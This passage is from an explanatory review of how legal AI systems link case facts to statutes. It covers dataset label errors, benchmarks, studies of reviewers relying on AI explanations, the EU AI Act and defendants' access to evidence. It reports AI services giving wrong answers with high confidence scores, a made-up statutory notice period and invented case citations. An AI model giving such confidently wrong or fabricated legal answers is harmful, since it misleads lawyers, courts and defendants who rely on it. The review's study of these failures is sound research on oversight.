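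Floro and colleagues also found that two-thirds of their best system's false links fell on disputed pairs, and they conclude that models fail where experts disagree. But disputed pairs made up 56% of the pairs whose final answer was no, so a false link was only about 1.6 times as likely on a disputed pair as on an undisputed one. Expert disagreement is a useful warning, but a reviewer can't assume that links on undisputed pairs are correct.

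### Facts written by someone who knew the outcome

A table of links also needs a list of facts, which researchers usually take from the judgment. The judge has already chosen and worded those facts to support a decision. In the hit-and-run case, one of the six facts states that the driver "escaped after the accident" and bears the main responsibility. Linking that sentence to the article that defines escape takes little more than matching words. The list also states that the driver called the police and then drove away, and it is harder to decide whether that counts as escape. At the European Court, according to *From Dissonance to Insights*, the statement of facts is the registrars' subjective summary of what the parties presented.

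A court that used such a system before judgment would have no settled list of facts. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong et al., 2024) describes a dispute over a restaurant lease. The tenant produced a closure application and chat messages to show that it had moved out on 31 May. The landlord claimed that the tenant was still there on 7 July. The judge accepted the landlord's date, so the tenant owed rent for June. Each version of the facts could be correctly linked to the law on rent, but a reviewer can't tell which version is true by reading a statute.

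To measure how much the judge's version helps, Liu and colleagues collected 657 Chinese civil cases with the plaintiff's claims, the evidence from each side and the facts that the judge found. Language models predicted whether the court would accept each claim fully, partly or not at all. These are the averages for four general-purpose models:

| What the model received besides the claims | Accuracy |
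|---|---|
| The evidence | 46.7% |
| The evidence and the facts that the model inferred from it | 48.2% |
| The facts that the judge found | 50.5% |

Giving the models the judge's facts raised their accuracy by less than four percentage points. Whether the defendant had submitted evidence mattered more. Even with the judge's facts, the models were right on 57.5% of claims when the defendant had submitted no evidence, but only 45.9% when the defendant had.

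The order of the evidence also affected some predictions. Claude 3.5 predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.4% when the defendant's came last. The true rate was 17.2%. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Today's models would probably do better, but the task may also have been unrealistic, because the researchers took their descriptions of the evidence from the judgments. These summaries may leave out much of the original detail.

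For a pending case, a table of links could have a separate row for each side's version of a disputed fact. A reviewer could then check the law under both versions and leave the choice between them to the judge.

### Labels that were never about the facts

Some gold labels are poor standards because nobody derived them from the facts. In one case that Pawar and colleagues print as an example of section numbers leaking into the text, a man petitioned for arrears of pay and pension. The description mentions that he had been arrested in a criminal case under Sections 302, 34 and 452, and the dataset gives those three sections as the correct answer. Section 302 punishes murder, but the petition is about money. A fact-level system that correctly did not link the pay dispute to Section 302 would be marked wrong.

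Pawar and colleagues noticed such cases while inspecting random examples and don't estimate how common they are. They masked the numbers, which keeps a program from copying the answer but doesn't correct wrong answers. Masking also hides dates and sums of money. The researchers argue that these details rarely matter for choosing a section, though they matter a great deal where a provision sets a threshold.

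An older collection of European Court cases has a different fault, which is that many cases are mislabelled. Namazov and colleagues checked its 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation" and found that the label was correct for only 652. Most of the others, 2,612, were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected the application without examining its merits. A late application, for instance, can be inadmissible even if the police did torture the applicant. In other cases the Court had found a violation, but the case was mislabelled because the written conclusion didn't contain keywords such as "violation".

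If a system linked a beating to the article on torture in one of the inadmissible cases, the link would be scored as wrong, even though the Court had never considered the question. Cleaning the data can fix such errors. In the later collection that Chalkidis and colleagues released with their paragraph-selecting model, 726 of the 762 training cases labelled "no violation" were labelled correctly.

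### Rules that don't fit into single cells

When the labels are clean and the facts are settled, a lawyer can check many links by reading one sentence and one provision, but some rules don't divide into such one-to-one links.

Some facts establish an offence only in combination. Under the Indian Penal Code, rioting requires a group of at least five people. Suppose five sentences each place one attacker at the scene. No single sentence is enough to establish rioting, so an annotator has to link all five to the rioting section or none of them. If the annotator links all five and a reviewer later removes one because that person had an alibi, a program that lists every provision with at least one link would still list rioting, although the four remaining people are too few for the offence.

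In an example that Adhikary and colleagues print from PROSLEX, their experts linked an attack on a landowner to rioting, but the printed facts name only three attackers. Either more attackers appear elsewhere in the judgment or the link is wrong, and the marked passages don't show which.

A case file may not state a fact that the statute requires. Theft, for example, requires that the owner didn't consent, but a police report may describe a man taking a bicycle from a neighbour's shed without mentioning permission. The owner probably didn't consent, but the report has no sentence to link to that condition. The system could add a row stating that the file contains no sign of consent, but to check that row, the reviewer has to read the whole file, which is the work that links are supposed to save.

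Suppose a woman stabs a man who is strangling her. The stabbing is linked to the provision on homicide, and the strangling to the exception for self-defence. Both links are correct, but a yes in each column doesn't show that self-defence can defeat the charge. The table also needs a rule for what happens when both provisions apply, such as a logical formula that a solver uses.

If a contract requires "reasonable" notice and the landlord gave ten days, two lawyers can agree on every fact and on the governing provision but still disagree about the link between them. Legislators often choose vague words like this on purpose, to let courts decide case by case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that neither better search nor teams of AI agents can solve this problem, because nobody can break these terms down into well-defined factors.

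In common-law countries, many rules come from earlier decisions instead of numbered provisions. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer could be liable to a woman who said she had found a snail in her bottle. The decision can be read narrowly, as a rule about manufacturers and consumers, or broadly, as a rule about anyone whose carelessness could foreseeably injure someone else. Linking a badly wired toaster to this case is correct on either reading, but linking a careless driver to it is correct only on the broad one. Before a reviewer can check the link, somebody has to write down the rule, and lawyers may disagree about the wording.

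### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that even ordinary rules have an "open texture". General words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of cases where it is uncertain whether they apply. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a private car. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the case of an ambulance. A judge would normally compare the possible readings, consider the rule's purpose and justify a choice. A language model that answers only "yes" makes that choice without showing the alternatives, and the answer looks like a fact about the word "vehicle". A single 1 in a table linking facts to statutes hides the choice in the same way.

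How a judge reads a rule also affects which facts seem relevant, and the facts can change that reading. In 1943 the German legal theorist Karl Engisch described the judge's gaze as wandering back and forth between the rule and the facts. In the case of Fan, the Beijing driver whose passenger posed as the driver, somebody who takes flight to mean driving away might leave the passenger out of the summary. The passenger's role matters only if flight includes evading responsibility, and cases like Fan's prompt a court to consider that reading.

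Floro and colleagues describe a related effect in written judgments. When a case is clear, the court just states that the rule applies. When it is borderline, the court has to discuss the facts in detail, and the sentence that states the legal decision can read like a finding of fact. A program that separates facts from law before linking them may then label the most important legal step as a fact.

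This complicates the advice to lock the links before the model proposes an outcome. A system that can't revise its list of facts would miss anything that only a second reading of the law reveals. An alternative is to let the system revise the list but keep every version and record what changed and why, so that a reviewer could tell a better reading from a rationalisation.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) accepts that some legal arguments may be neither provable nor disprovable, and that there may be no single correct way to put them into formal logic. It suggests that a program could still check their structure. When a court balances constitutional rights, for example, the program could check that the argument discusses every affected right, in the right order and with valid steps between them. This partly answers the objection that vague standards can't be broken down. Courts have developed lists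 of considerations for some of these standards, and a reviewer can check that each item has a fact beside it, but can't use the list to decide whether ten days' notice was enough.

### Too rigid or too loose

Tu and colleagues built their benchmark, JusticeAxis, around this problem. It contains 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, each with three judgments written by law professors and practising lawyers. The first gives the court's actual decision. The second, called "rigid", applies the matching statute and ignores the circumstances. The third, called "ungrounded", argues from the story but uses legal grounds that the record doesn't support.

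The researchers assign each prediction to whichever of the three judgments has the closest outcome. If *d* and *d*′ are the types of outcome and *s* and *s*′ the lengths of the sentences, the distance is

ρ = λ₁ · [*d* ≠ *d*′] + λ₂ · |log(1 + *s*) − log(1 + *s*′)| / log(1 + *s*ₘₐₓ)

The bracket equals 1 if the types differ and 0 if they match, *s*ₘₐₓ is the longest sentence in the data, and the two λs are weights. The logarithm makes the difference between one year and two count for more than the difference between ten and eleven.

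The table converts the published percentages for the 128 test cases into numbers of cases. The first five rows use the model Qwen3.8-27B. The "element graph" records the finding and evidence for each element of the offence, and the "experience notes" describe how courts have treated comparable circumstances.

| System | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
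| Qwen alone | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Older method with one agent per element | 105 | 19 | 4 |
| Full system | 109 | 12 | 7 |
| Full system without the element graph | 100 | 11 | 17 |
| Full system without the experience notes | 105 | 14 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 alone | 120 | 7 | 1 |

The older method works through the elements one at a time, much like a table of links. It cut ungrounded outcomes from 39 to 4 but left rigid ones at 19. Removing the element graph from the full system raised ungrounded outcomes from 7 to 17 but barely changed rigid ones. Recording the elements apparently keeps a model close to the evidence but doesn't help it identify when the usual penalty is too harsh or too lenient. The smaller differences in the results table could easily be due to chance.

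The distance compares only outcomes, so a result labelled "rigid" may come from reasoning that was not rigid. It also treats the court's decision as the right one, although another judge might reasonably have chosen a different sentence. Tu and colleagues note that the same findings on the elements can lead to different outcomes, depending on aggravating and mitigating circumstances and local practice. A reviewer could therefore confirm every element and still have no standard for checking the sentence.

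### What a disputed link is good for

Lawyers who disagree about a link will often disagree about the final label too, so disagreement about links is not in itself a reason to prefer a whole-case classifier. With links, they can at least see where they differ. In Fan's case, two lawyers could accept every other row of the table and argue only about whether using a false driver counts as flight. If it does, the range is three to seven years in prison, and if it doesn't, the maximum is three. They can also run the case both ways, and if the outcome stays the same, the disagreement makes no difference to this defendant.

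The annotation studies give this reply some support. The French experts had labelled single passages, so the third expert could sort their disputes by cause and found that many concerned the boundary between fact and law. In the European study, the researchers could trace disagreements to missing information about the legal claim. A list of cases in which two experts predicted different outcomes would have been much less informative.

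The table has to show when a link is in dispute. The Chinese corpus records the result of each third vote only as yes or no, so the training data doesn't show which 9,600 cells the lawyers disagreed on. The network computes a probability for each link, but a value near the threshold could mean either that lawyers disagree or that the wording is uncommon in the training data. A model trained on the separate votes could display a predicted split next to each link, which would be more useful to a reviewer.

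A link that the system never proposes also can't draw attention to a dispute. If a program left Fan's cell blank, the two lawyers might never discuss their disagreement.

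## Whether judges, lawyers and defendants can use the links

Links make a decision easier to audit only if reviewers who have them catch more errors than reviewers who don't. The closest controlled test is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on lawsuits by companies that buy old debts.

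### Law students checking debt cases

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the plaintiff by default. In Los Angeles, defendants respond to 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff have to check that the plaintiff has met the statutory requirements. They have about four minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases with default judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

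They built an assistant that separately checks each requirement, such as California's rule that the complaint state the date of the last payment. The program retrieves the most relevant pages, and a language model copies the passages that bear on the requirement. The program discards any passage it can't find in the original file. From the remaining passages, the model writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and a short explanation, with a citation that opens the page. This is very close to a fact-level link, and it connects the fact to a single element of the statute.

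The researchers trained law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. The counts below, calculated from the published precision and recall, show which errors they avoided in 204 reviews per group. A false alarm here means judging a requirement unmet when the plaintiff had met it.

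| Requirement | Defects | Missed without / with assistant | False alarms without / with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 / 1 | 42 / 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 / 7 | 25 / 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 7 / 1 | 13 / 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 3 / 2 | 26 / 9 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 / 3 | 22 / 11 |
| Total | 89 | 22 / 14 | 128 / 70 |

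With the assistant's help, the students made 66 fewer errors on these five requirements. They raised 58 fewer false alarms but found only eight more real defects, and most of the gain in defects found came from one requirement, which involves comparing the amounts in two documents. Missed defects matter more than false alarms for an absent defendant.

These errors are also in the plaintiff's papers, whereas an auditor of an AI system looks for errors in the AI's output. The students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but students without the assistant tended to do better on the same questions. Some students evidently accepted a wrong recommendation and its citations on a question they would have answered correctly alone.

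The experiment also can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations, because no reported group saw recommendations without citations. At 12 cases per student, 204 reviews would take about 17 students, so the results seem to cover only about half of the 66 participants.

Citations saved the most time, about 30% to 34%, on requirements that make the reviewer search many pages for one fact. For the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, the saving was 18% and not statistically significant. This suggests that citations mainly help reviewers find the relevant passage. Reviewers still have to decide whether it satisfies the law.

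### Explanations, sources and trust

Experiments outside law have better separated the effect of showing reasons from the effect of showing sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty.

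Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people accepted wrong verdicts. They did so 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with reasons for the verdict and 32% with reasons for the uncertainty. But the explanations made people check less. Without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got explanations. If a legal AI system prints a fluent paragraph beside each link, reviewers may read the paragraph and skip the case file.

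In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a language model. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. This favours a plain link to the fact and the provision over a written justification, although the experiment used general rather than legal questions.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison missing from the Los Angeles study, between evaluators of early-stage innovations who worked without AI, with AI verdicts alone, or with verdicts and reasons. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar comparison at a social-impact competition, where verdicts alone improved decisions. Adding reasons did not improve decisions, but it made evaluators follow the AI more often and made them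 less likely to challenge it when it was wrong.

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead people when no reasons are shown. In the tutoring experiment *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made more errors with wrong AI suggestions than without AI, whether the suggestions came as bare labels, with reasoning or with highlighted text.

Studies with legal reviewers have mostly measured speed or confidence. In *Towards Explainable AI* (2021), people reviewed computer-written legal summaries with parts of the source document highlighted. They worked faster with highlights based on attention weights, but not with highlights based on a method for attributing the summary to its source. In *Artificial intelligence and renegotiation of commercial lease contracts affected by pandemic-related contingencies* (2022), Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues showed 138 people with legal training a predicted rent reduction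 for an invented case. The judges among them became markedly more confident in the prediction after seeing which facts had influenced it most. The survey didn't test whether their confidence would have fallen if the prediction had been wrong.

Legal structure without linked facts may not help much. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, had 41 students predict the outcomes of fair-trial cases from the facts. Nineteen of them had studied a model that breaks the right to a fair trial into issues and factors. These 19 agreed with each other slightly more often than the other students did (71% against 69%), but the researchers found no significant differences between the groups. The students who had studied the model still had to match the facts to the factors themselves, whereas a table of links would provide those matches.

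### What experts rate when they rate an explanation

Developers often ask lawyers to grade explanations, which takes less work than testing whether the lawyers can find errors. Nair and Anish (2026) did this in *Vichara* for a system that predicts the outcome of Indian appeals. Vichara splits a case document into "decision points", each of which records a legal issue, who decided it, the result and the reasons. It keeps the points that the present court decided, summarises that court's ruling, and compares the summary with what the appellant wanted. It then writes an explanation under headings such as facts, applicable law and reasoning.

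Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models. One scale, linking, measures how well an explanation connects the facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome. The top score of 5 requires a strong and coherent justification that clearly supports the predicted decision. The advocates saw each prediction before they rated its explanation.

GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged 4.96 out of 5 for linking, but its predictions were right only about 80% of the time. Three raters scored 25 explanations, so at most three of the 75 ratings were below 5. If the sample was typical, about five of the explanations supported a wrong prediction, and most of their ratings must still have been 5s.

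The advocates applied the scale correctly. It rates how well the explanation supports the prediction, so a skilful argument for the wrong result should get a 5. The scale therefore measures plausibility, not whether lawyers can detect a wrong outcome.

Among the other models, too, higher accuracy did not always come with better linking. Mistral-7B was the least accurate of the four on both datasets but had the second-highest linking score, 4.44. Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate but scored 3.77 for linking.

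Vichara still offers some support for recording intermediate steps. When Nair and Anish removed the decision points, accuracy on 56 cases fell from 80% to 72%, and the linking score fell from 4.96 to 4.10. They could have tested whether the steps help reviewers by giving the advocates a mixture of right and wrong predictions and asking them to identify the wrong ones.

### Confident answers about amended law

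John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, studied the errors that AI services make and the habits of the students who use them. They wrote 60 problems in Indian contract law, based on decided cases but without the names and dates. They gave the problems to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. Each service had to answer as a senior judge, giving a definite verdict, the statutory authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

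Fifty of the problems tested established doctrine. The other ten concerned specific performance, a court order that makes someone carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Indian judges used to have discretion over such orders, but a 2018 amendment made them the normal remedy, with some exceptions.

| Service | Right on established law | Right on amended law | Wrong answers in total | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more |
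|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46 of 50 (92%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 40 of 50 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 36 of 50 (72%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI gave high confidence scores to every wrong answer, so the scores would not have helped a reviewer spot the errors. The instruction to rule like a supreme court judge may have contributed to the high scores.

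John and colleagues suggest that the services relied on the many judgments that predate the amendment. The evidence for this is weak, because each service got only one more problem wrong on the amended law than on the ten problems about damages and contract terms. The problems on the amended law may instead have been harder.

In one problem, a seller breaks a contract, and the buyer immediately pays someone else to complete the transaction and sues for the cost. Section 20 of the amended Specific Relief Act requires at least 30 days' written notice first, but Perplexity's answer gave a made-up notice period of seven days. A reader could catch this error by checking the current text of Section 20, but not from a reference to the section alone. In another problem, Meta AI's answer treated a 2022 Supreme Court ruling on the amendment as settled law, although the court had recalled it in late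 2024.

For the second part, the researchers surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 79% had come across invented case citations, and more than half of those had seen them several times. Students who had seen them several times rated their own habit of checking citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who reported none. Just over half of all students said they checked only "sometimes". About 82% knew that citing an invented case in court could lead to consequences for contempt, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

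The researchers suggest that a bad experience teaches students to check, but it is just as likely that checking leads to the bad experience, because a student who rarely checks citations will rarely discover an invented one. Some of the 21% who said they had never seen one may have seen several without knowing it. The survey also didn't test whether the students could spot errors, so it can't show how they would have handled the wrong answers from the first part.

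### An experiment that would test the premise

None of these studies compares legal reviewers who see outcomes with fact-level links to reviewers who see the same outcomes without them. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues more broadly that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so together they don't provide evidence that a lawyer can apply to a particular case.

A direct test could use real criminal cases and three groups of court clerks. All three would get the case file, the statute book, and the same predicted provisions and sentence. The first group would get nothing else, the second would also get highlighted paragraphs, and the third would get links, each with the cited fact and the text of the provision. Half of the predictions would contain a planted error, such as a provision that doesn't apply, an omitted provision, or the right article with the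 wrong clause. Some cases should also combine correct links with a wrong sentence, to test whether the links make reviewers trust the sentence too much.

The researchers would measure how many faulty outcomes each group rejected, how many correct ones it rejected, how long its reviews took, and whether its reviewers could identify the faulty step. The last measure matters because a clerk can sense that a sentence is too high without knowing why.

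Suppose clerks without links catch 60% of the faulty outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75% with links at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 152 faulty cases per group. If each clerk reviewed 12 cases, six of them faulty, each group would need 26 clerks. The real number would be somewhat higher, because decisions by the same clerk aren't independent. A large court could easily run a study of this size.

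### What the law asks of judicial AI

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Whole-case classifiers and fact-level systems both fit that description if a court uses them on pending cases. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a preparatory task. A provider might claim this exemption for a table of links, but each link applies a provision to a fact, which is close to what the Act describes as high-risk.

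The Act's duties on logs, transparency and human oversight were due to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act doesn't specify that a judicial system's log must contain reasons or links, so a whole-case classifier can comply without them. A table of links might still fall short if it omits times or version numbers. The court must normally keep any logs it controls for at least six months, which may be too short for a late appeal.

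Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the people using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Links help with this, but the provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limitations. For a system that links each fact to a statute, useful instructions would give the error rates for links in each area of law, with missing links counted separately from false ones.

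Under Article 14 of the Act, which covers human oversight, the people in charge must be able to interpret the output and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, as *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) quotes the Act. Links give a judge something specific to reverse, but correcting a link can change the outcome only if the outcome depends on the links. Links also don't guarantee that a judge will stay aware of the risk of over-relying on the output, and the experiments with written reasons suggest that some explanations make people less critical.

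A judge's signature can also hide poor oversight from the public. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People generally considered a decision by an algorithm less fair than one by a human, but this gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal review makes a flawed process look legitimate. A log of which links the judge opened, and for how long, would at least show when a review lasted only a few seconds.

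Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Links could supply many of those elements. To understand the system's role, the defendant also needs to know whether the judge followed, changed or ignored its output, which the links can't show.

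China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. Under these opinions, AI may assist judges but not decide cases in their place, its results serve only as a reference, and judges remain responsible for their decisions. The opinions also call for the logic behind a system's suggestions to be open to review and to be explainable, testable and verifiable. A table linking each fact to a statute article helps make the logic explainable and verifiable, because a reviewer can compare each link with the article, but testing requires access to the running system. The opinions assign this review to the responsible bodies, so they don't by themselves give defendants access to the table.

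### What a defendant can obtain

Even a perfect record doesn't help a defendant who can't see it. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) examined lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. They found that the side challenging a system often has to explain why it needs access, but can't do so properly without the information it is asking for.

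One example is TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. Parties disputed access to its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. A California court reasoned in 2015 that published descriptions of the method were enough. In 2021, a New Jersey court granted access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The court also heard about a similar program whose source code contained an undocumented design choice, and which was later shown to overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

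Fact-level links would have helped in some disputes of this kind. In a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, the defendant could see his score and check the answers used to produce it, but he could not see how the program calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that this was enough for due process. A record of the intermediate steps would have given him specific claims to dispute.

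But links could also make it harder to get access to the model itself. A company that has handed over a readable table can argue that the defendant already has an explanation and doesn't need the model. If the table has little influence on the outcome, the defendant would be left challenging the table instead of what produced the outcome. The DNA case shows why a developer's description can't replace an independent test.

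Cen and colleagues list seven things that the two sides often have unequal access to: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They argue that one kind of access can sometimes replace another. A defence expert who can't inspect the model's internals might learn as much by submitting altered cases and examining the logs. With a legal AI system, the expert could run the defendant's case without the disputed fact. The company could then protect its code while giving the defence more than a printed explanation.

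The defence also needs the time and the tools to check citations. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender described legal research programs that cite real cases for principles those cases don't contain. Automatic checkers aren't yet a good substitute for reading the source. In a test reported in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), GPT-5 found 84% of the false citations, but its F1 of 0.55 implies a precision of about 41%, so most of its warnings were false alarms. *Who Checks the Citations?* also points out that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a further disadvantage. A record for defendants should therefore include the text of each provision, so that they don't have to pay to look it up.

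### What a usable record would hold

An entry in the record has to let a stranger check the link years later. For the minute-book case, one might look like this, with an invented page number, score and correction:

| Part of the entry | Example | What it lets a reviewer do |
|---|---|---|
| Fact and source | The president and secretary allegedly inserted a clause; complaint, page 4, lines 10–14 | Compare the fact with the file, and see that it is an allegation |
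| Provision and version | Section 467 of the Indian Penal Code, with its text on the date of the alleged forgery | Apply the law that was in force |
| Link and element | Yes; the minute book treated as a "valuable security" | Dispute one condition instead of the whole section |
| Score | 0.64, with a threshold of 0.60 | See that the system only just recorded the link |
| Model version | The model, instructions and settings used that day | Run the same system again |
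| Human changes | A clerk changed "yes" to "no" because a minute book isn't on the section's list; name, time, and outcome before and after | See who corrected what, and whether the correction had any effect |

The version of a statute matters because the same section number can refer to different rules. India replaced its Penal Code in July 2024 and renumbered the offences. The errors over the Specific Relief Act occurred when a system applied a rule from the wrong period.

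The score is useful only if tests show that links scored 0.9, for example, are right about nine times in ten on similar cases. A "9 out of 10" confidence rating that a model generates for its own answer doesn't meet that standard, as Meta AI's 19 wrong answers show.

When people change a system's output, their reasons should be recorded as carefully as the links. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than an algorithm recommended. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which didn't predict misconduct particularly well. An auditor can't tell a good correction from a bad one if the record contains only "judge overrode recommendation".

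The record should also keep the rejected links between facts and provisions that came closest to the threshold. The prototype in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) could serve as a model. It extracts individual facts from a witness's testimony, stores each with its page and line numbers, and lists the facts that a summary omits. In one example, the summary mentions a $10 million life insurance policy, and the prototype warns that the cited passage supports the amount but not the words "life insurance". The researchers haven't tested it with users, and its list of facts can be incomplete because a language model writes it.

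Finally, the court has to be able to run the version of the model named in the record. Cen and colleagues note that companies update and retire models, and that nobody can then examine the model that produced a disputed result. A court that rents a model over the internet should therefore require the provider to keep that version available until the time for appeals has passed.
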